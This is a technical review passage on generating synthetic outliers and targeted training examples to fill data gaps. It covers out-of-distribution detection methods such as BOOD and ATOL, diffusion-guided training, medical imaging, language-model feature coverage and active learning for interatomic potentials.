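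A follow-up by the same group, *Generatively Augmented Neural Network Watchdog for Image Classification Networks* (2021), is less informative. Bui, Amigo and Marks applied the method to German traffic signs, with 20,000 CIFAR photographs as outliers. They tested the second network by itself only on generated images. They also compared the complete system with a classifier that had no watchdog, rather than with the autoencoder alone, so the improvement they report could come mostly from the autoencoder.

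### From low-likelihood features to class boundaries

Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS; Du et al., 2022) generates outliers as feature vectors rather than images. It fits a Gaussian to each class's features, samples from it and keeps the least likely points. If all classes share one covariance matrix, these are the points with the largest Mahalanobis distance from the class average. The network then learns to reject them. DreamOOD (Du et al., 2023) also samples unlikely features but turns them into images with a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it step by step.

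An unlikely feature vector need not lie near a boundary between classes, where Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, expect outliers to be most informative. Their algorithm looks for that boundary directly:

1. Train an image encoder so that each image's feature vector $z$ is close to $\Gamma(y)$, the vector that CLIP, a model trained on images and text, computes for the name of its class. With a temperature $t$, the loss is

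$$-\log \frac{e^{\Gamma(y)^\top z/t}}{\sum_{j} e^{\Gamma(y_j)^\top z/t}}$$

2. Move each training feature step by step in the direction that increases its classification loss $\ell$, and count the steps until the predicted class changes, up to a maximum of 100:

$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_z\, \ell(f(z), y)\big), \qquad \alpha = 0.015$$

3. Keep the 5% of features that needed the fewest steps.
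4. Move these features across the boundary and then two steps further.
5. Insert each resulting vector into a text prompt in place of the class name, and let the diffusion model Stable Diffusion draw the picture. The experiments used 1,000 pictures per class, or 100,000 in total.
6. Train a new classifier on the real labelled images, with the generated pictures as outliers.

In the last step, the loss is the usual cross-entropy plus a weight $\beta$ times

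$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[-\log \sigma(\phi(E(x)))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[-\log\big(1-\sigma(\phi(E(x)))\big)\big]$$

where $E$ is the energy, $\phi$ is a small network that converts it into a familiarity score, and $\sigma(a) = e^a/(1+e^a)$ turns that score into a probability. Unlike outlier exposure, this loss does not directly demand equal class probabilities for outliers.

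Liao and colleagues tested BOOD on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. For CIFAR-100, the test outliers were house numbers, textures and three collections of scenes. For ImageNet-100, they were plants, textures and two collections of scenes. The table shows the average detection results for five of the 14 methods they compared, and each method's accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Method | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ImageNet-100 FPR95 | ImageNet-100 AUROC | ImageNet-100 accuracy |
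|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 80.19% | 0.7707 | 79.04% | 48.68% | 0.8946 | 87.64% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 74.25% | 0.7951 | 79.04% | 41.38% | 0.9120 | 87.64% |
| VOS | 73.98% | 0.7948 | 78.56% | 49.02% | 0.9003 | 87.50% |
| DreamOOD | 40.31% | 0.9015 | 78.94% | 38.76% | 0.9202 | 87.54% |
| BOOD | 10.67% | 0.9742 | 78.03% | 35.37% | 0.9244 | 87.92% |

The improvement on CIFAR-100 would matter in a search for missing data. If 100 of 10,000 inputs come from a gap that resembles these outliers, an energy detector at the usual threshold flags about 20 of them and BOOD flags about 89. Each also wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900 inputs, so the share of flagged inputs that come from the gap is 4% with the energy detector and 15% with BOOD. BOOD lowers ordinary accuracy by about one percentage point. On ImageNet-100, BOOD's lead over DreamOOD is only 3.4 points of FPR95, and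 VOS does worse than the nearest-neighbour distance, which needs no outliers.

### How much the choice of features adds

Generating DreamOOD's images took about as much time and storage as generating BOOD's, so BOOD's lead on CIFAR-100 probably comes from where its outliers lie rather than how many there are. Liao and colleagues also ran something close to a random-selection baseline. When they pushed randomly chosen features to the boundary instead of those already nearest to it, the FPR95 on CIFAR-100 rose from 10.67% to 44.26%. Guidance made a much larger difference here than in AHA, where random labels gave most of the benefit.

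The direction in which the features are pushed seems to matter less. When Liao and colleagues added random noise to the features instead of following the gradient, the FPR95 was 18.99%. They do not specify whether they added the noise to the same selected features. If they did, choosing the right starting points accounts for most of BOOD's advantage. These comparisons cover only CIFAR-100 and rely on settings such as the number of extra steps, and they describe no separate outliers for choosing those settings.

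### Outliers unlike the generated ones

A detector can learn only from the outliers its generator makes. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) argues that generated outliers should cover the entire boundary of the training data and reports that an earlier generator was not diverse enough to do so. Full coverage is hard to achieve. A 28-by-28-pixel digit image has 784 values. If realistic digits varied in only 16 independent ways, the number of features in the watchdog's autoencoder, 768 independent directions would lead away from them. The watchdog's generator makes one image per digit, so it tries only one direction from each.

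Möller and colleagues measured the mismatch in an experiment on artificial sine waves. Because they knew the process that generated the waves, they could also draw true outliers from its extremes. On a scale where the largest distance between any two of their datasets is 1, the true outliers were 0.375 from the familiar waves. The three sets of generated outliers were between 0.76 and 0.84 from the familiar waves and between 0.95 and 1 from the true outliers, so they were closer to the familiar waves than to the true outliers. Möller and colleagues consider the large distance from familiar data an advantage of their sampler, but it also means that the sampler missed the nearby outliers that are hardest to detect.

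Detectors trained on the generated waves had F1 scores within 2% of that of a detector trained on true outliers. The F1 score combines the share of outliers caught with the share of flags that are correct. However, each detector's test data appear to have come from the same source as its training data. If so, the result shows that generated waves are easy to recognise, but gives little evidence of whether the detectors would recognise the true outliers.

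BOOD's results on real outliers are mixed. On CIFAR-100, the detector accepted about 5% of textures and 5% of house numbers. Neither looks like a blend of two known classes, so some of what the detector learned carried over to very different images. But on ImageNet-100 it accepted 51.88% of textures, compared with 12.92% for the nearest-neighbour distance. A team that replaced this simpler score with BOOD would have been worse at detecting that textures were missing from its training data, even though the average FPR95 improved.

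New classes that resemble known ones are also difficult to detect. Liao and colleagues tested two collections of images from such classes, with ImageNet-100 as the training data. BOOD accepted 54.37% of the images in NINCO and 75.48% of those in SSB-hard, slightly fewer than DreamOOD on both. The researchers did not include a detector trained without synthetic outliers, so it is unclear whether either method helps with these classes. At BOOD's rate on SSB-hard, a team would find about 25 of 100 gap images at the usual threshold.

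### Generated outliers that show known classes

BOOD also includes an extreme example of bad outliers, a variant in which Liao and colleagues skipped the push across the boundary and decoded the selected features unchanged. The pictures presumably showed known classes, and the network learned to reject them. Its AUROC fell to 0.078, meaning that in 92% of pairs of a familiar image and a real outlier, it ranked the familiar image as the more unusual one.

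Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources*, point out that a generator trained on familiar images often produces familiar content, such as a recognisable horse. They found that detection became worse as the share of such images among the outliers increased. These images are hard to filter out because a filter built without real outliers also makes mistakes.

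ATOL, a method from Zheng and colleagues, tolerates flawed images by building an artificial detection task. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. Zheng and colleagues define one dense cluster of lists for each class, treat images from the clusters as familiar, and treat images from everywhere else as outliers. They train the generator to preserve distances, so that lists far apart produce images far apart. Another loss pulls the features of each cluster's images towards those of real images from the matching class. If the detector separates the clusters from the outliers and represents the clusters like real images, it should also separate real images from the outliers. This argument requires both conditions to hold closely, but training can only approximate them.

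ATOL's average FPR95 was 14.66% on CIFAR-10, 55.22% on CIFAR-100 and 51.80% on ImageNet. The best of five earlier generator-based methods had 26.68%, 70.73% and 72.50%. The CIFAR-100 figure is not directly comparable with BOOD's, because the networks and the test outliers differ. When the clusters and the outliers could overlap, the FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rose to 87.64%, so keeping them apart is essential.

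Realism was less important. A generator with random weights gave 20.78% on CIFAR-10 and 65.69% on CIFAR-100, better than all five earlier methods. A stronger, trained generator reduced these figures to 8.61% and 36.72%. Realism therefore helps, but an unrealistic outlier can evidently be more useful for training than a realistic image of a class already in the training data, such as a horse in CIFAR-10.

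### Accuracy when known objects look different

A team with too few night images also needs to know how training on synthetic outliers affects the classifier's accuracy on night images. The BOOD experiments do not show this, because they measure accuracy only on ordinary test images. The main comparisons of ATOL and the tests of Soft Brownian Offset measure only detection.

In experiments by Li and colleagues, outlier exposure with real outliers lowered accuracy on altered images of known classes. This is the closest evidence on synthetic outliers, which could do the same damage if they resemble such images. For instance, a picture generated to fall between "pedestrian" and "cyclist" might look much like a real pedestrian in poor light. Training on it could make the network more likely to flag that pedestrian, which helps find the gap in the training data, but less likely to classify the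 pedestrian correctly.

In *Out-of-Distribution Data Generation for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Industrial Systems*, Kafunah, Verma and colleagues (2023) generate synthetic anomalies for a model that diagnoses faults in steel plates. They use a generative model to estimate the region that normal process data occupy, then use that estimate to sample outliers. They report better detection and greater robustness to distribution shifts, which they attribute to better estimates of the model's uncertainty. An operator can use these estimates to judge when not to trust a diagnosis, but the model still cannot identify a type of fault it has not learned.

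A team can avoid the possible loss of accuracy by leaving its classifier unchanged and training a separate copy as the detector. For BOOD on CIFAR-100, the whole procedure took about 17 hours of computing, and roughly half of that was spent training the final network. Before relying on the copy, the team should compare it with a simple score on several kinds of real outliers, including some labelled images of known objects in unfamiliar conditions.

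## Experiments that generate labelled examples for a model's weak points

Unlike synthetic outliers, examples from targeted generation have class labels, so they can be used to teach a classifier the right answers for inputs it handles poorly. The label usually comes from the prompt. For example, an image generated from the prompt "school bus" is labelled "school bus" in the training set.

The methods below use the model's uncertainty, its errors, or shortages that the developers already know about, such as too few examples of a rare disease, to choose what to generate. None uses an out-of-distribution detector for this, so the experiments test whether generated data can repair a weakness once someone has found it.

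### Steering a generator towards uncertain images

Deliberate Practice, which Askari-Hemmat and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, alternates between training a classifier and generating images for it:

1. Generate a first set of images from the class names with the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.5, and start training the classifier on them.
2. Check the classifier's accuracy at regular intervals on a set of real labelled images.
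3. When accuracy has stopped improving for a set number of checks, generate new images on which the current classifier is uncertain.
4. Add these to the training set, resume training and return to step 2.

The real images only decide when to generate more. The classifier never trains on them.

The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the classifier's probabilities:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} p_c(x)\log p_c(x)$$

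An image with a probability of 0.98 for "bus" and 0.02 for "truck" has an entropy of 0.10, and an even split between the two gives 0.69. To produce images with high entropy, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues change the way the diffusion model removes noise. At each step $t$, the model normally moves the unfinished image $x_t$ in a direction $s(x_t, y)$ that makes it a more plausible picture of class $y$. Deliberate Practice adds a second direction, in which the classifier's entropy rises:

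$$\tilde s(x_t, y) = s(x_t, y) + \omega\, \nabla_{x_t} H(\hat x_{0,t})$$

Here $\hat x_{0,t}$ is an estimate of the finished image, computed from the unfinished one so that the classifier receives a recognisable input. The weight $\omega$ sets the guidance strength, and $\omega = 0$ gives ordinary generation.

Entropy measures only how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the known classes, so it is a signal of difficulty rather than an out-of-distribution score. A familiar picture can have high entropy because it is ambiguous. The guidance also steers away from unfamiliar pictures that the classifier confidently gets wrong, because their entropy is low. The method needs a class name to start from, so it can add unusual school buses but cannot show that electric scooters are missing from the training data.

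The images change with the classifier's weaknesses. Early in training, the guided pictures of school buses often had odd colours or were nearly grey. Later ones had unusual shapes and viewpoints. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues also found that, for images the classifier got wrong when they were added, it had made fewer errors earlier in training. This supports their theoretical argument for updating the selection regularly.

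### How much the guidance adds

On ImageNet-100, Deliberate Practice reached 74.3% accuracy with 1.9 million generated images. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 73.3% with 6.5 million images and trained for about six times as long. On ImageNet-1K, the best earlier method reached 54% with 64 million images. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues claim to have generated eight times fewer, but neither of the two runs in their results table matches that ratio exactly. One reached 54.1% with 6.5 million images, about a tenth as many as the earlier method, and the other reached 55.1% with 9.1 million, a seventh as many.

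These comparisons mix the effect of the guidance with other differences between training procedures. A fairer test changed only $\omega$ and kept the procedure and the final number of images the same. Accuracy on ImageNet-100 rose from 61.58% without guidance to 68.04% with $\omega = 0.05$, a 17% reduction in errors. The unguided run corresponds to a random-selection baseline, so the choice of examples clearly matters here.

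Adding more unguided images would not have matched the guided results. The table shows runs of equal length on ImageNet-100, and the guided totals include a first set of unguided images.

| Generated images | Guidance | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130,000 | No | 59.44% | 33.32% | 55.95% |
| 4,000,000 | No | 62.32% | 36.43% | 60.89% |
| 128,000 | Yes | 62.68% | 35.95% | 62.55% |
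| 3,138,000 | Yes | 68.88% | 45.76% | 71.26% |

Increasing the number of unguided images thirtyfold improved results on ordinary photographs by less than three percentage points. About 128,000 guided images did slightly better than four million unguided ones, although Askari-Hemmat and colleagues claim only a 7.5-fold saving for this dataset. A guided image takes 1.82 times as long to generate, but needing far fewer images more than makes up for this. Generating a large pool and keeping only the highest-entropy images also worked, but it needed about five times as much computing and gave a smaller improvement.

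Generated images were still a poor substitute for real ones. A classifier trained on 130,000 real photographs reached 88.5% on ImageNet-100, and one trained on 1.3 million reached 82.6% on ImageNet-1K. A team filling a gap normally has a large real training set already. These experiments cover the case where it has none, so they don't show how much the guided images would help when added to real ones.

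### Results on shifted images

Askari-Hemmat and colleagues also tested their classifiers on four collections that differ from the usual test photographs. ImageNet-V2 contains newly collected photographs of the same classes, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. These are the results for ImageNet-100.

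| Training images | V2 | Sketch | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130,000 real | 76.4% | 37.1% | 60.8% | 33.5% |
| 6.5 million generated, earlier method | 72.3% | 42.0% | 59.4% | 17.1% |
| 1.9 million generated, Deliberate Practice | 66.3% | 52.0% | 76.6% | 25.9% |

As training data, the guided images did about 15 percentage points better than real photographs on drawings and renditions, but worse on both collections of photographs. On ImageNet-V2 they also did six points worse than the earlier method. With all 1,000 classes, Deliberate Practice did better than the earlier method on all four collections, but again did better than real data only on drawings and renditions.

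Some of the advantage over real data must come from the generator, which learned from pictures across the internet, including drawings. Training on even 130,000 images from the earlier method, made without guidance, gave better results than training on real photographs on ImageNet-Sketch (41.8%) and ImageNet-R (64.2%). Guidance also helped. In the runs of equal length, 3.1 million images with guidance did about nine points better on drawings and ten on renditions than four million without it. Perhaps the oddly coloured buses prepared the classifier for pictures in which colour is unreliable.

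Nobody told the generator to make drawings, so this gain is a by-product. That is encouraging for a team that cannot predict what inputs its system will receive. It gives less assurance that the procedure will fix a particular gap, because the same procedure helped a great deal with one kind of shift and did worse than unguided images with another.

### Starting from difficult real images

A team with real training data can start from the examples that its model handles badly. In *Diffusion Curriculum*, Liang, Bhardwaj and Zhou (2024) treat every image of a rare class as hard when a dataset has very few examples of some classes. For blurred or obstructed photographs from wildlife cameras, they pick the images for which a trained classifier gives the correct class a low probability.

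The second criterion finds confident mistakes, which entropy misses. If the classifier gives "deer" a probability of 0.99 for a picture of a wolf, the entropy is low, but so is the probability of the correct class. However, the criterion requires labels, so it cannot reveal a kind of input that is entirely absent from the images the team has already collected and labelled.

From each hard image, Liang and colleagues generate a range of variants. They add noise to the real image and let the diffusion model remove it, with a text prompt that names the class. A setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 determines how much of the original survives. Out of $T$ denoising steps, the process runs only the last

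$$t(\lambda) = \lfloor (1-\lambda)\,T \rfloor$$

With 50 steps and $\lambda = 0.8$, the model runs ten steps, and the result stays close to the original image. With $\lambda = 0$, it runs all 50, and the result depends only on the prompt. Low values of $\lambda$ produce images of clear, typical animals that may look nothing like camera-trap photographs, while high values keep the original's blur and clutter.

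The classifier then trains on images generated with different values of $\lambda$ at different stages. For rare classes, training moves on a fixed schedule from varied, text-driven images to ones that resemble the real photographs. For wildlife images, the method measures in each round which value of $\lambda$ has brought the most progress on validation images and uses that value next.

On ImageNet-LT, where classes have between 5 and 1,280 training images, accuracy on the rarest classes rose from 4.4% to 23.64%, and overall accuracy rose by 4.02 percentage points. The large improvement was on rare classes, which developers can find by counting labels. On the wildlife photographs, which are closer to the problem of unfamiliar inputs, average accuracy per class rose by a modest 2.1 points on familiar data and 2.7 points on shifted data. Both results are compared with training without the method,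 so they do not show how much of the gain came from choosing hard images and how much from having more images.

### Keeping the difficult part and changing its surroundings

*Preserve the Hard, Regenerate the Rest* (Röhrich, Gleißner and colleagues, 2026) does separate the two. It deals with segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. Labelling one street scene for this task can take up to 90 minutes.

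Their method computes the entropy at every pixel of a training image and averages it over the area that each class occupies. It keeps the classes with the highest average entropy, adding them in order until they cover at least 10% of the image. If the network's predictions for buses are uncertain, for example, the bus stays unchanged and a diffusion model paints a new street around it. The network then trains on the real and altered images together, with a loss that counts only the original pixels in the altered ones. The new street provides context but is left unlabelled, which avoids label errors there. The procedure can be repeated with the improved network.

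To find out what the selection contributes, Röhrich and colleagues changed only the rule for choosing which part of the image to keep. They used a tenth of the Cityscapes dataset of urban street scenes and measured the overlap between predicted and correct areas, averaged over the classes. A perfect segmentation scores 100.

| Part of the image kept | Average overlap | Buses | Trains |
|---|---|---|---|
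| No altered images | 69.60 | 56.83 | 56.04 |
| Classes with the most confident predictions | 70.06 | 53.74 | 59.45 |
| Randomly chosen classes | 70.61 | 59.69 | 59.89 |
| Most uncertain classes | 71.67 | 68.04 | 57.12 |

Random selection produced 1.01 points of the 2.07-point gain, so the guidance accounts for about half. The standard deviation over five runs was 0.45 or less for each rule, so the difference is probably real. The benefit varied widely between classes. Guidance beat random selection by more than eight points on buses but did worse on trains. After two more rounds, the score for trains reached 65.28 because the selection had shifted towards them.

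After three rounds, the average gain was 2.64 points on Cityscapes, 3.68 on aerial images from the UAVID dataset and 1.57 on driving scenes from BDD100K. With all the Cityscapes training images, the average gain on Cityscapes fell to 2.23 points. In that setting, one round scored only 0.07 points more than an existing method that redraws every foreground object, so careful selection seems to matter most when real data are scarce. Röhrich and colleagues report all results on validation images, including their comparisons of settings, so the figures may be slightly optimistic.

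The method's main strength is that it keeps the bus's original pixels, but this also means it can't add night-time buses to a training set that has none, even if the generator puts a dark street around a bus. *FreeMask* (2023), an earlier segmentation method, instead generates whole images, and makes more of them for layouts on which the network's loss is high. This can change how the bus itself looks, but it brings back the risk that the image won't match its labels.

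### Generated patients and unfamiliar hospitals

In medicine, developers often know which patients their data lack. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, trained diffusion models to generate medical images for a chosen diagnosis, sometimes together with a hospital or a demographic attribute such as sex. They generated each diagnosis as often as it appeared in the real data, but every value of the attribute equally often. Then they trained classifiers on mixtures of real and generated images, or in one case on generated images alone.

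Equal sampling addresses the hospital shortcut that Compton and colleagues found in chest X-rays. If every diagnosis is equally common at both hospitals in the generated images, traces of the hospital in an image carry no information about the diagnosis.

Ktena and colleagues tested classifiers for three kinds of medical image on examples from hospitals or populations that had supplied no labelled training data. The first kind showed tissue samples that may contain breast cancer, which hospitals stain differently. The best classifier trained with generated images also used random colour changes. On an unseen hospital, it was 48.5% more accurate, in relative terms, than one trained on unaltered real images. But it was only 3.2% better than one trained on real images with random colour changes, so most of the improvement was available without a generator.

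The second test used chest X-rays. The researchers trained the generator and the classifier on about 201,000 images from one American dataset and tested the classifier on another. The average AUROC for five conditions rose by 5.2% in relative terms, and the difference in AUROC between men and women shrank by 44.6%. The researchers gave the generator only the diagnosis as its instruction, so the gain cannot come from targeting a group missing from the training data. It more likely comes from variety in the generated images.

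The largest improvement came in dermatology. Ktena and colleagues limited one sex to at most 100 training images, then trained on American patients and tested on Australian ones. Generating images with both the diagnosis and the sex specified raised the share of high-risk conditions that the classifier caught by a relative 63.5% over the baseline, and narrowed the difference between the sexes by a factor of 7.5. This result best supports targeted generation under a shift in population. However, the generator had also trained on unlabelled images from the Australian dataset, whereas the classifiers in the comparison had learned only from labelled American ones. A team with wild data could do the same, using its unlabelled inputs to train a generator on what the new conditions look like.

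*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that fairness gained on familiar data by removing demographic shortcuts did not carry over to shifted data. The paper did not study generated images, but its finding is a reason to test a model separately on data from each new hospital, as Ktena and colleagues did.

### Missing features in a language model's training text

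For language models, the counterpart of a missing kind of image might be a missing topic, skill or type of request. *Less is Enough* (2026) looks for such gaps with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a long list of features. Only a few features are active for any one text, and people can often recognise what they stand for. The method applies to post-training, which adapts a model to particular tasks after its initial training on a large body of text. It works as follows:

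1. Run texts from the target task through the language model and record which task-relevant features they activate.
2. Do the same with the synthetic texts in the current training set.
3. List the features that appear in the first group but not in the second:

$$F_{\text{miss}} = F(\text{target texts}) \setminus F(\text{synthetic texts})$$

4. Generate new texts intended to activate the missing features, and add them to the training set.

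Suppose customers' messages to a bank activate features for lost cards, exchange rates and suspected fraud, while the synthetic messages activate only the first two. The method would then request messages about fraud. Comparing the two collections fits the definition of a data gap more closely than measuring entropy does.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) compares a similar method with untargeted generation. The aim was to build a dataset that activates a chosen list of safety-related features. With the same budget, texts generated for specific features covered 99.74% of the list, while random generation of safety-related texts left a substantial part uncovered. Sampling from an existing collection of safety texts improved coverage slowly once only rare features remained.

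That comparison controls for the amount of data, but the method directly aims to increase coverage, so a high figure is expected. A model could already handle suspected fraud well even if its synthetic training texts never mention it, and then the new texts would add little. Showing greater reliability would require training a model on each set of texts and testing both on real requests. The method also shares a limitation with feature-based detectors. If the language model represents two kinds of request in the same way and one is missing, the gap will not show up in the subtraction in step 3.

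### Generated images compared with retrieved ones

An image generator learns from a large collection of real pictures, some of which may already show what the team needs. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested whether generating images is better than finding real ones in that collection. They adapted CLIP, the model of images and text introduced earlier, to five classification tasks, using either images generated with Stable Diffusion 1.5 or real images from LAION-2B, the two billion captioned images that generator had learned from. They found the real images by searching for captions that contained the class names or had a similar meaning.

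Retrieved images did as well as generated ones or better on every task. The difference was largest for classifying types of aircraft, where 139,000 generated images raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7%, while the same number of retrieved images raised it to 82.7%. About 15,000 retrieved images improved accuracy as much as 500,000 generated ones. On some of the other tasks, generated images lowered one measure of accuracy, while retrieved images never did. Adding generated images to the full set of retrieved ones also made the aircraft classifier worse.

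The result has a theoretical basis. All of the generator's information about the Airbus A320 comes from its training pictures, so its output cannot contain more information about the aircraft than those pictures do. The output can contain less, and many generated A320s had the wrong number of engines or the wrong arrangement of wheels.

To separate the effect of such mistakes from that of blur and other traces of the generator, Geng and colleagues passed the retrieved photographs partway through the diffusion process. Even slight processing lowered accuracy on aircraft, so the traces do harm. But heavily processed photographs, in which the engines were still correct, remained much more useful than fully generated images, so the mistakes do harm too. The traces mattered less on the broader classes of ImageNet, where a cat is still recognisable after heavy processing.

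These findings are compatible with those on Deliberate Practice. Geng and colleagues requested images by class name, without feedback from the classifier, and Askari-Hemmat and colleagues showed that such feedback makes generated images much more useful. However, the earlier methods that Deliberate Practice was compared with all used generated datasets. The missing test would rank retrieved real images by the classifier's entropy and compare the top of that list with an equal number of guided generated images. Until someone runs it, there is little reason to assume that guided generation works better than searching real images with the same kind of guidance.

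A team short of night scenes should therefore search its own recordings and public collections first. This search can fail if the subject is rare, since even two billion images yielded only 139,000 usable pictures of the aircraft classes. The collection may also be private, as medical images often are. Geng and colleagues suggest that generators could also combine things that rarely appear together in the original pictures. A generator that has learned about wheelchairs and snow might produce a person in a wheelchair on a snowy crossing, even if no photograph in the collection shows one. Geng and colleagues did not test this, and their experiments measured accuracy on ordinary test sets, not under distribution shift.

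### Wrong labels, unrealistic images and shared ignorance

Guiding a generator towards difficult images makes wrong labels more likely. When asked for a school bus that the classifier is uncertain about, the generator can produce an unusual school bus, a truck, or an unrecognisable shape, all labelled "school bus". In the Deliberate Practice experiments, raising the guidance strength $\omega$ from 0.05 to 0.07 lowered accuracy from 68.04% to 66.88%. Keeping only the most uncertain images from a very large pool also reduced performance beyond a certain point, which Askari-Hemmat and colleagues attribute to harmful outliers. This agrees with the theoretical result that hard examples are the best choice only when their labels are good.

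The segmentation experiments measured the damage from bad labels more directly. A network trained on real images alone scored 69.60. When Röhrich and colleagues also trained on the generated pixels under their old labels, and left in the small distortions that the generator had caused in the preserved areas, the network scored 69.10. With the same uncertain classes and the same generator but reliable labels, it scored 71.67, so the bad labels had cancelled the entire benefit of selecting those classes.

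Filters catch only some of these errors. Liang and colleagues and Geng and colleagues both used CLIP to discard images that did not match their class name. Geng and colleagues kept only the best 30% of each class, but the aircraft with the wrong engines still got through. *Task-Conditioned Detail Allocation for Synthetic Segmentation Data* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter check designed for segmentation. The method generates six candidates from a real image and its label map, then blurs them and checks whether a reference model's responses change in the regions labelled as each class. It keeps up to two candidates and considers up to two more for local repair.

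People can also inspect a sample. In the study by Ktena and colleagues, three dermatologists each rated 488 of the generated skin images and judged only half of them good enough for a diagnosis. Their first diagnosis matched the requested condition in 56% of cases, close to the 54% that other dermatologists achieved on real photographs. The two groups rated different images, so the figures may be close partly by luck. The classifiers improved even though many of the images were poor, which suggests that an image can help training without convincing an expert.

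It is harder to generate examples of things the generator has not learned. In the guidance formula, the term $s(x_t, y)$ keeps every image close to what the generator has learned to produce, so guidance from the classifier's uncertainty cannot add a subject that the generator has never seen. Ktena and colleagues warn that a generator may be unable to depict some combinations of disease and patient, or may always depict the same narrow selection, and that incorrect images can make the classifier confidently wrong. The danger is greatest when the generator and the classifier learned from the same data, because they then tend to have the same gaps. Röhrich and colleagues expect smaller gains in medical imaging because general-purpose generators have learned little about it.

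Such an error could stay hidden. Suppose the generator has seen few electric scooters and draws every one as a child's kick scooter. A classifier trained on those pictures would do very well on more generated pictures but fail on real electric scooters on the road. Testing it on fifty real photographs of electric scooters that neither model was trained on would be enough to expose the problem.

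## Evidence from atomic simulation, where missing data can be computed

Targeted generation can fail when a generated picture does not match its label. Atomic simulation largely avoids this problem because a physics calculation can provide the correct label for almost any arrangement of atoms.

A machine-learned interatomic potential predicts the total energy of a group of atoms from their positions and elements. The force on each atom usually follows from how that energy changes as the atom moves. A molecular dynamics simulation uses the forces to move every atom forward by a short time step, usually one or two femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), and repeats this up to millions of times. The forces can also come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical method, but its computing time rises faster than the number of atoms. A potential trained on DFT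 results needs orders of magnitude less computing time, according to *A practical guide to machine learning interatomic potentials* (Jacobs, Morgan and colleagues, 2025).

A data gap here is a kind of atomic arrangement that simulations reach but the training set lacks. For example, a potential trained on perfect crystals may be badly wrong about the same material in a disordered state. If the elements stay the same, such gaps resemble covariate shift, because nobody has to define a new class.

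Labels computed with DFT contain DFT's own errors, which more DFT results cannot correct. The calculation may also fail for physically absurd arrangements of atoms. DFT also takes enough computing time that it is worth choosing carefully which arrangements to label. One potential for aluminium needed 6,300 DFT calculations, each on more than 100 atoms, to cover eight crystal structures.

Smaller examples can reduce the computation needed. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Small-Cell-Based Fast Active Learning of Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, trained potentials for potassium on repeating cells that started at two atoms. This took up to 100 times less computation than training on 54-atom cells, and the potentials still described boundaries between solid and liquid, which do not fit into such small cells. Most potentials add up energies that depend on each atom's immediate surroundings,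 so a new example may only need to contain the surroundings missing from the training data.

### The extrapolation grade

D-optimality is a method for detecting when a potential extrapolates beyond its training data. It works as follows:

1. For each training structure $x$, compute how strongly the predicted energy $E$ depends on each of the potential's $m$ parameters. This gives a list of $m$ numbers, $b(x) = (\partial E/\partial\theta_1, \dots, \partial E/\partial\theta_m)$.
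2. Choose $m$ training structures whose lists, treated as vectors, span the largest possible volume. These structures form the active set, and their lists form the rows of a square matrix $A$.
3. Write the list of a new candidate as a combination of the rows of $A$. The extrapolation grade $\gamma$ is the largest absolute coefficient:

$$c(x) = b(x)\,A^{-1}, \qquad \gamma(x) = \max_j |c_j(x)|$$

Suppose a potential has two parameters and the active set is (1, 0) and (0, 1). A candidate at (1.5, 0.2) equals 1.5 times the first vector plus 0.2 times the second, so its grade is 1.5, the larger coefficient. A grade above 1 counts as extrapolation. A candidate at (0.5, 0.4) has a grade of 0.5 and counts as interpolation.

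Each coefficient is also the factor by which the volume would change if the candidate replaced that member of the active set. The two original vectors span a square with an area of 1. Replacing (1, 0) with the candidate increases the area to 1.5, while replacing (0, 1) reduces it to 0.2, so the algorithm replaces (1, 0). The replaced structure stays in the training set, and its grade relative to the new active set is 0.67.

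The grade limits how much the potential can magnify its own errors. If the energy depends linearly on the parameters, the predicted energy of the candidate is 1.5 times that of the first active structure plus 0.2 times that of the second. An error of 0.01 electronvolts (eV) in the first prediction then contributes 0.015 eV of error to the candidate's predicted energy, compared with 0.5 eV if the coefficient were 50. Many potentials are not fully linear, so the method uses a linear approximation around the fitted parameters.

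Mild extrapolation is often harmless, so programs usually apply two thresholds above 1. *Accelerating global search of adsorbate molecule position using machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Klimanova, Rybin and Shapeev, 2024) used thresholds of about 2 and 10 to study how molecules settle on metal surfaces.

| Grade | Action |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 | Continue |
| Between 2 and 10 | Save the configuration and continue |
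| Above 10 | Save the configuration and stop, because the predictions are no longer reliable |

The candidate at (1.5, 0.2) would therefore count as extrapolation, but the program would not collect it. Once the runs end, the program selects the most useful of the saved configurations, computes their energies and forces with DFT, and refits the potential. It repeats this procedure until every run finishes without crossing the upper threshold. For carbon monoxide on palladium, the final training set had 799 structures. The potential predicted an attachment energy of −2.410 eV, compared with −2.427 eV from DFT.

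That result shows that the loop can work, but not that the grade chose better examples than another rule would have. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, a review by Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin (2026), describes a test in which Podryabinkin and Shapeev simulated 128 lithium atoms at the melting point and compared the extrapolation grade with a fixed schedule that added a configuration every 100 steps. The fixed schedule used 1,500 additional DFT calculations and extended the time before failure from 15 to 150 picoseconds. With the grade, about 50 additional calculations were enough for half a microsecond of simulated time, spread over parallel copies, without any failure.

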